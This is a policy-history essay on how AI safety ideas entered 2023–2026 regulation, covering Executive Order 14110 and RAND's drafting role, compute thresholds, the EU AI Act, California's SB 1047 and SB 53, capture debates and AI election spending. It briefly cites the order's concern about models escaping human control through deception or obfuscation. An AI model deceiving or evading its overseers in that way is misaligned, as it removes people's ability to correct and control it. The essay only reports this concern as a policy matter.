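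Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI and a member of the CSET group behind the chip controls, had taken the subject seriously for much longer. In a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, he said he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems soon, quite possibly during Trump's second term.

Reed's and Buchanan's different routes fit Kingdon's distinction between leaders who set the agenda and specialists who supply the options. The release of ChatGPT can explain why Reed suddenly wanted an AI strategy, but much less about why the strategy contained a rule about 10²⁶ operations.

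### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The companies had to report:

- their training activities, and how they protected these from sophisticated threats;
- who owned the model's weights, and how they kept them safe from theft;
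- the results of their safety tests, including attempts to make the model do something dangerous.

The definition of such a model covered systems that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Any defence official might have listed the first two. AI safety researchers had studied the third for years, and hardly anyone else had, so its inclusion is good evidence that at least the field's ideas had reached the drafters.

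Until Commerce wrote a fuller technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a specialised model might be dangerous at a much smaller size. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster with that capacity could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

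Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets presidents demand information about industries that matter to national defence. Using it meant Biden did not have to ask Congress, but the power to demand information did not let him license models or stop their release. The order therefore fell well short of the licensing that Altman had recommended in May and that Luke Muehlhauser had included in his list in April.

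### RAND's part in the order

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to write the order. *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Best of AI's summary of the report, cites an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting as the evidence. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz cited Politico as finding that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and others there gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Cruz opposed the order, which he thought was a plan to control speech, but on this point he was repeating Politico.

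A RAND spokesman told Politico that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions of Biden's executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes him describing RAND's job as researching critical topics and sharing the results. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible with Politico's report, since a recommendation written in the language of an executive order is also a draft, and Matheny's staff could have written one without him.

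Biden's order also resembled RAND's public proposals. In written testimony to the Senate earlier in 2023, Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs, and gave 10²⁷ "bit operations" as an example of a threshold. The order used the same law for the same purpose. Its threshold was also similar, though it counted ordinary operations. A bit operation count multiplies the number of calculations by the number of binary digits in the numbers involved. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, 10²⁷ bit operations come to about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary ones, a little below the order's threshold.

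Cruz gives more weight to Alstott's testimony of 19 September 2023, and says the order included all six of its recommendations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND staff were already sending text to the White House, Alstott could have been publicly recommending measures he knew were in the draft. Matheny's earlier proposal is stronger evidence, because drafting had probably not begun when he made it.

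This is the clearest documented case in 2023 of an organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded influencing the content of a government decision, but it doesn't show that the funder directed the work. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* dates the larger of its two 2023 gifts to October, too late to have paid for most of the drafting, though the first gift came early enough. Matheny had also wanted officials to understand computing power long before either gift. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a critical article about CSET, acknowledges that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to the think tank do not prove that its donors dictated their opinions.

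Nobody has published RAND's drafts. Comparing them with the signed order would show whether RAND wrote the reporting duty or edited one that the White House had already chosen. Until the drafts are published, it is fair to say that RAND helped write section 4, but not that the order would have lacked that section without RAND.

### The rest of the order

Section 4 is one of eight sections of the order that assign work to the government. The others cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers and patients, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The order required the Labor Department to write principles for employers on AI at work and guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law against discriminatory algorithms. Other agencies had to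 look at software that screens tenants and at the personal data the government buys from brokers.

Safety had a larger place in the order than a count of sections suggests, because section 4, on safety, is the longest and contained the main new duties for private companies. Most of the passages on workers and civil rights asked agencies for guidance or reports. But the order required minimum safeguards wherever federal agencies used AI in ways that affected people's rights, including checks for discrimination and a way to appeal to a human. It stated that these safeguards derived partly from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

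Researchers outside the safety network also had influence in the White House. The executive order explicitly credits the Blueprint, which sociologists and civil rights researchers produced, but it does not credit RAND's work. Joy Buolamwini, who had exposed racial and gender bias in facial recognition software, was among the experts Biden met in San Francisco in June 2023.

The order gave much of the follow-up to NIST, the standards agency, where the Commerce Department set up an American AI Safety Institute. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who started on the same day, recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Congress never authorised or funded the institute. The department paid for a very small staff out of what Reich calls "couch change", and Stanford lent him to the government free of charge. Christiano was another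 important member of staff to come from the safety movement, but the office he joined had little money and no legal authority of its own.

### What a compute threshold measures

The number in a compute threshold is a count of the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

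Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve the model. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations, far below both the EU and American thresholds. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold but below the American one. Outside researchers estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

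A rough cost estimate shows why a threshold of 10²⁶ operations appealed to legislators. Suppose a good AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold then takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million. A company knows before it starts whether it will spend that much, and a university or small business almost never will. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the main argument for regulating "frontier" models is that governments could deal with a handful of developers and leave everyone else alone.

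The number of operations used to train a model measures effort and is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods let companies get the same abilities from fewer operations, so later models below a fixed threshold can be as capable as those it was meant to cover. And because the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, a fixed threshold soon covers more models than intended. Researchers argued about these problems at the time, and critics such as the AI developer Jeremy Howard warned that rules for powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies. The count of operations remained in use despite the criticism because nobody has found an equally simple measure of danger.

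### How the threshold got into law

No one could propose a threshold for training runs until someone had measured them. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published an analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every few months since 2012. CSET's researchers then took up computing power as a policy tool, but the chip controls of October 2022 set limits based on the performance of chips and supercomputers, not on the number of operations used to train a particular model.

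Proposals came quickly in 2023. The pause letter in March set its limit at GPT-4, which was easy to understand but hard to enforce because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the model. Matheny proposed a numerical threshold to the Senate. On 22 May, two days before Altman met Sunak, OpenAI's leaders wrote that an international authority should oversee projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute.

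In July, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and gave training with more than 10²⁶ operations as one simple way to identify them. Biden's order, signed less than four months later, used the same number. Perhaps the White House took it from the paper. But 10²⁶ was also the first round number above the amount used to train GPT-4, so the White House might have chosen it independently to cover the next generation of models and none of the existing ones. The order doesn't explain the choice.

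Safety researchers wrote the proposal together with employees of companies that expected to come under the rules. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at universities and think tanks. They included Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, who moved to the British institute that autumn; Tantum Collins, who had worked in the White House; and Kevin Wolf, the former export control official.

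On the preparation account, this was a success, because specialists spent five years turning a research statistic into a rule and had it ready when officials wanted one. A critic would reply that companies helped set the threshold for who counts as dangerous, and that officials heard less about alternatives, such as a threshold based on the number of people a system affects. Both descriptions are accurate. But the companies had duties under the threshold they helped set, so anyone alleging capture would need to show that a different threshold would have served the public better.

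Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce also adopted the word "frontier". It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, after four of the leading developers had founded the Frontier Model Forum.

### The last weeks of bargaining in Brussels

Members of the European Parliament were finishing their version of the AI Act when the pause letter came out. On 17 April 2023, a dozen of them, including the two who led the work on the Act, replied with an open letter. They thought parts of the pause letter alarmist but were also concerned about very powerful AI. They promised rules for such models and asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to call a summit. So one of the safety movement's campaigns did reach the people drafting the law, but ChatGPT had already made their draft look out of date.

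In June the Parliament voted for duties on the makers of all foundation models. In the autumn, negotiations with the member states moved towards extra duties for only the most powerful models. In mid-November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models as such. They wanted companies to write codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them.

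France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral, in Paris, was only months old, and one of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just raised a large sum from German industry. Both companies argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves, because heavy rules for models would hold back Europe's few competitors to American companies. A former minister lobbying his old government for a company in which he holds shares is about the clearest case of industry influence in 2023. Unlike the companies in the usual account of industry capture, though, Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted governments to worry less about the dangers of powerful models.

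The Parliament refused to give up binding rules. Safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute also wanted to keep them, as did an association of small technology firms, whose members feared that they would otherwise carry the legal burden for models they had bought from others. Early in the long session that ended on 8 December, the negotiators agreed to keep binding rules.

The resulting rules have two levels. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its maker must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold or add a smaller model to the list. France won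 some concessions. Makers of openly released models are exempt from much of the paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Macron still complained a few days later that Europe was going to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent.

The EU's threshold looks borrowed from the United States, since it uses the same measure and came less than six weeks after Biden's order, but it is ten times lower. With the largest training runs growing fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The Commission explained at the time that 10²⁵ would capture the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Europeans were writing duties for models that people were already using, whereas the Americans had wanted information about the next generation. The threshold was also well above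 anything Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released, which must have made it easier for the French and German governments to accept.

The Act's preamble cites "international approaches" that had identified risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It puts harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation in the same list of systemic risks. "Alignment" in this sense is a term from the AI safety field, and the Bletchley declaration had used very similar language a month before the EU deal. It seems that by December the drafters in Brussels could take the vocabulary of AI safety from other governments' documents, without hearing it from an advocate.

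The European record contains much less about the people involved. No reporter has found people like the Horizon fellows in the negotiating teams, or a group that supplied text as RAND did. Ritchie and colleagues, who know the field well, write of the systemic-risk category only that "another regulatory target was proposed", and do not say who proposed it.

### The three decisions against the three accounts

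| Decision | Preparation account | Capture account | ChatGPT account | Where the record is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: summit and institute | Strong on staff, moderate on content | Companies had access and limited the testing; nothing shows donors setting policy | Strong on attention, though the policy changed only after further warnings | Who first suggested the summit to Sunak in 2023 |
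| United States: Executive Order 14110 | Strong on the content of section 4 | RAND had the funding and helped to draft; nothing shows the funder directing it | Strong on attention for Biden and Reed, weak for Buchanan | What RAND's drafts said, and who chose 10²⁶ |
| European Union: general-purpose AI rules | Moderate on content, through the threshold and the language of alignment | Strong evidence of lobbying by European companies, who wanted weaker rules and won only part of what they asked for | Moderate, because work on general-purpose AI had begun earlier | Who proposed 10²⁵, and whether anyone with ties to safety donors worked on the text |

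## Who gained, and whether other harms were pushed aside

People who say that AI companies captured policy disagree about what the companies wanted. Many civil society critics think they wanted weak rules, or rules about dangers so remote that the rules would not affect anything they sell. Birhane and colleagues compare AI companies with the tobacco, drug and oil industries and want binding rules for officials' dealings with them. Investors such as Marc Andreessen think the leading companies wanted heavy rules, which they could afford and smaller competitors could not. The companies' record on actual bills is a good test of both accounts.

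### Baptists and bootleggers

The investors' version comes from economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how such rules win public support, using the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to keep them. Bootleggers liked the bans because they made money on Sundays, when they had no legal competition. The two groups didn't have to plot together, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that such alliances need not be cynical.

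Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published that June. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could destroy society. His bootleggers are company heads who would profit if the government approved a few AI vendors and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He added that anyone paid a salary or grant to spread alarm is probably a bootlegger too, which would cover much of the network Open Philanthropy funded.

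In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also rejected the accusation.

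The two versions of the charge lead us to expect different things:

| | If the companies wanted weak rules | If the companies wanted heavy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Binding bills | They praise regulation in general, then oppose or dilute particular bills | They support bills that are expensive to comply with |
| Who pays | Hardly anyone | Smaller rivals and open-source developers |
| Election money | Goes to opponents of regulation | Goes to supporters of regulation |
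| Result | Promises and disclosure | Licences that few companies can get |

A rule keeps out competitors only if it costs them proportionally more. If complying costs $2 million a year, a company that spends $100 million on a single training run will hardly notice, but a start-up with a $4 million budget would lose half of it. Exempting the start-up mostly removes the larger company's advantage. So for Andreessen's argument, the most important detail in any of these bills is the threshold for exemption.

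### The licensing proposals of 2023

The best evidence for Andreessen's version is Sam Altman's testimony to Richard Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke safety rules. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing later that month. In September, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework for a law with an independent licensing body.

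OpenAI had the most popular chatbot at the time, so it had more to gain from a barrier to entry than almost anyone. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not stop smaller companies, open-source projects or small-scale researchers. Leach is suspicious of this and treats it as an appeal to the American dream by a company with no record of protecting small competitors. Still, a company trying to shut out small developers would be unlikely to ask for their exemption.

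Other large companies didn't want licences. At the same hearing IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Google told the Commerce Department that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, without a new central regulator. In October Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of trying to capture AI regulation.

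The Blumenthal and Hawley framework never became law. By May 2025 Altman had dropped his support for licensing, and he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models. Self-interest could explain both positions, since by 2025 OpenAI had strong Chinese competitors that an American licence could not keep out. It could also explain why OpenAI privately lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category, which TIME reported a month after Altman's 2023 testimony. But OpenAI's support for licensing in the US after lobbying for lighter rules in the EU is hard to explain fully with either the insiders' account or the critics'.

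*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, and the danger of companies using one against their rivals would support its case. Yet it describes the technology industry in recent decades as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats."

### Two California bills

Companies can support licensing in a hearing at little risk. Their response to a bill that might pass is more revealing, and California's legislature has considered two such bills.

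State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

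OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed this bill, though they should have welcomed it if the leading companies wanted heavy rules with a high threshold. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Anthropic at first offered support only if Wiener made changes, including an end to the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. He accepted many of these changes, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill throughout.

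Andreessen Horowitz answered the point about the threshold by noting that many start-ups build on models that larger companies, such as Meta, let anyone download. If Meta feared lawsuits over what strangers did with its models, it might stop releasing them, and the start-ups would suffer even though the bill exempted them. This is a reasonable argument about side effects, but it isn't evidence that anyone intended them. Meta, which had the clearest view of this danger, was on the same side as the start-ups.

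One person who supported the bill on safety grounds might also have profited from it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI models for safety, and the bill's audits might have brought it customers. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. Its main duties fall on developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law has no audit or shutdown requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less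 than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any of these developers.

| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Left most of the public argument to trade associations, which opposed it |
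| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Campaigned against | Objected that it regulated how companies develop AI |

Anthropic best fits Sacks's description, because it supported state rules that its rivals resisted. But SB 53's revenue threshold exempts nearly all start-ups, as Amodei pointed out in his reply to Sacks. The law also mostly requires what the leading companies already did voluntarily, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting it and could expect careless competitors to have to catch up. That is a real commercial advantage, but over other very large companies. People who believed the risks were serious would also have supported the law, and Anthropic employs many such people, so we can't tell from its support whether it was acting as a Baptist or a bootlegger.

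The two bills fit the civil society account much better. Most of the industry opposed the stronger bill, which failed, and the bill that passed cost companies much less. But this account may not fully explain the veto, because Newsom gave his own reason for it, and some academics and members of Congress had also opposed the bill.

### What policy experts saw

Early in 2024, Kevin Wei, then a fellow at RAND, interviewed 17 close observers of policymaking about how companies influence it. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two of the interviewees were current or former congressional staff, five were researchers, six worked at American advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, and four were policy specialists in Europe and Britain. Wei showed them a table of ways an industry might influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI. Two colleagues then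 independently sorted the answers into categories.

The channels that came up most often were:

- **Agenda-setting (15 interviews):** influencing which problems and solutions officials consider.
- **Advocacy (13):** lobbying, private meetings and social events.
- **Academic capture (10):** influencing universities through funding, jobs and access to computing power.
- **Information management (9):** withholding facts about AI models or choosing which to release.
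- **Status (7):** the deference officials show to technical experts and famous executives.
- **Media capture (7):** influencing what journalists report.

Only four interviewees chose donations and gifts as an important channel, though one more expected them to become important.

If companies were using extinction to divert officials from present harms, we would expect to see it in the interviewees' accounts of agenda-setting. Some interviewees said that companies steered discussion towards particular problems and uses of AI. One AI ethics researcher, for example, thought the heavy focus on generating text and images allowed police, military and surveillance uses to be ignored. But the interviewees' main examples of agenda-setting were arguments against regulation, such as the need to beat China or the economic value of open-source software. They also worried that voluntary commitments, like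 those the White House announced in July 2023, would become the template for later law.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One thought barriers to entry made no sense as a motive because few newcomers could afford billion-dollar training runs anyway. Another said AI companies did not yet have enough of a business to need protection. That reason no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic now earn billions of dollars a year. More than a year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the third interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law and make competitors match them.

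The study records what informed people believed, without hearing from the companies. Showing interviewees a list of mechanisms may also have suggested some of their answers. For the capture account, the study's biggest gap is that Wei and colleagues asked about industry but not about philanthropists. RAND was itself an Open Philanthropy grantee, and a similar study of donors by someone with no such connection would be very useful.

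### Money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 the disagreement among AI companies had reached congressional elections. Both sides used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The larger network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides the states' AI laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave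 millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator, was running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of election filings, published before the general election, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

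These donations are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's story of 2023, when he warned that the leading AI companies would use regulation to shut out everyone else. Three years later he was one of the largest donors to a network against strict regulation, alongside the president of the company most people would have thought he meant. Anthropic is again a large exception. Part of the industry's money now supports stricter rules, and that side outspent its opponents in the most expensive race, so it would be wrong to describe the safety camp now as a few idealists facing the industry's money.

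Neither network gained much from its spending. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum in a competitive general election race, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the experts he interviewed thought the donors had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending is better evidence of what the donors wanted than of what they achieved, although legislators who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to write an AI bill.

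### Whether extinction crowded out everything else

The capture account also holds that talk of hypothetical harms draws attention away from existing ones. Joy Buolamwini, the facial recognition researcher, wrote in October 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An editorial in the journal Nature that June had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday and deal with today's risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

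*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes step by step the causal claim that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. One step is that this talk increased hype and investment in AI, which then drew attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Another step is that the talk made technology executives more prominent in the debate. Executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

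Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw no news. The others read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real articles in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

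Reading about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it even made them think AI was slightly more capable of causing such harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

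One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, so some were likely to look true by chance. After a correction for this, the result fell just short of the usual standard of significance. The effect did not reappear in their third, larger experiment. Because they had published their hypotheses and methods in advance, they could not leave the contrary result out.

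This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about governments, which have limited time and staff. Participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, but a senator can't hold a hearing on every danger, and an agency engineer assigned to test for biological weapons can't also audit hiring software. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas officials may hear from the same advisers for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but notes that it doesn't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

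Whether present harms lose attention in a legislature can depend on whether we count their share of hearings or the total number. Suppose a committee holds four hearings on AI in a year, all about present harms. After a public scare it holds twelve, five of them about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 100% to 58%, but the number has risen from four to seven. A critic could call this displacement, and a defender could say that the scare helped everyone. Congress's attention to AI grew so quickly in 2023 that both could have been right.

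### Counting topics

Counting the topics of congressional hearings before and after the extinction statement would be the most direct test, but nobody seems to have done it. The available counts cover other documents.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the 18 reports that American state committees on AI had published. They recorded which risks each one mentioned and compared the results with academic writing on AI:

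| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Loss or misuse of private information | 44% | 59% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Concentration of power | 16% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

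Extinction did not crowd out other subjects in these reports. None of them discussed AI pursuing its own goals, the central fear of the safety movement. However, a mention of a subject may be only a sentence long. The result also may not hold for the federal government, which deals more with weapons and national security than states do.

The other count covers mostly federal documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how MIT researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify CSET's collection of about 1,000 AI policy documents. They first compared five models with human reviewers on six of the documents. The documents most often covered security flaws, failures of governance, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. They seldom covered concentration of power, environmental harm or the devaluation of human work. The researchers warn that the model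 tended to find more coverage than there was.

Both counts give critics some support, because concentration of power and environmental damage get little attention in either. These are also the harms most directly tied to AI companies' size and data centres. But the counts cannot show why officials neglected them. Corporate lobbying against competition and energy rules would produce the same pattern even if nobody who feared extinction had been involved.

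In her study of the Senate hearings, Leach argues that they obscured discrimination, energy use and other existing harms. But she blames this on the ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must lead. Senators spoke of curing cancer and stopping climate change as though AI had nearly done so. Blumenthal dismissed a pause in AI development because he didn't think it would happen, so the safety movement's most dramatic request fared no better than its critics' concerns. Two of the six hearings dealt entirely with present problems, namely journalism and faked election material.

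Some events support the claim that other harms were pushed aside. At the July 2023 hearing with Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, senators spent so long on extinction and related dangers that *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* grew from a planned few quotations into a transcript. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with those subjects. They deliberately gave extreme risks most of a prime minister's event, and people who worked on discrimination had good reason to resent it.

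Outside such events, work on present harms continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group up to then. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, but later delayed it amid industry opposition. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it had still passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI models. In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

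### How much of the charge holds up

The evidence supports the claim that AI companies worked to weaken binding rules and often succeeded. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, intent is now fairly easy to show, at least for the donors who paid for a campaign to override state laws. It is harder to show that the public was worse off, because people who wanted strict rules disagreed about which ones would help. It is harder still to blame this on the safety network, because its groups usually asked for the rules that the companies opposed.

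The evidence contradicts Andreessen's version as a description of the industry as a whole. His version still has some merit as a criticism of OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and of Anthropic if we assume the worst about its motives, but none of the three companies obtained a licensing system. The experiments also contradict the claim that warnings of extinction make the public care less about other harms.

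No one has tested whether concern about AI safety displaced attention to other harms inside government. Ministers and senators could have neglected the concentration of power because of what safety advocates or companies told them, or because the subject was difficult and would win few votes. A researcher could begin to test this by coding every congressional hearing on AI from 2021 to 2025 by topic and witness, then checking whether time spent on discrimination or competition fell in the committees that heard most about extinction. The transcripts are public, and an AI model could do most of the first reading.

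## What lasted after 2024, and what a second shock shows

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. AI companies no longer had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, and the section RAND had helped write had lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

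The repeal counts against the claim that safety donors had captured American policy, because a group with that much power should have been able to protect its most important rule, or at least make repeal slow and difficult. A critic can reply that the donors had captured only one president's staff, but any political faction can lose that kind of influence in an election. Supporters of the preparation account would expect the institutions and trained people to last, rather than the rule itself. If governments mainly react to shocks, official concern should have faded until AI made another alarming leap.

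### New names for the institutes

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. JD Vance, the new vice president, told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors, so the American government now held a version of the capture account. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British government complained, among other things, that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security.

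Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers gave it a new team on criminal uses of AI and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute went on studying weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the change affected safety researchers very little, but people who wanted it to study discrimination lost a subject that had been in its remit since 2023.

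In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had been a "guise" for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that would burden American companies. But it remained responsible for testing models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024, under Biden, to allow such tests.

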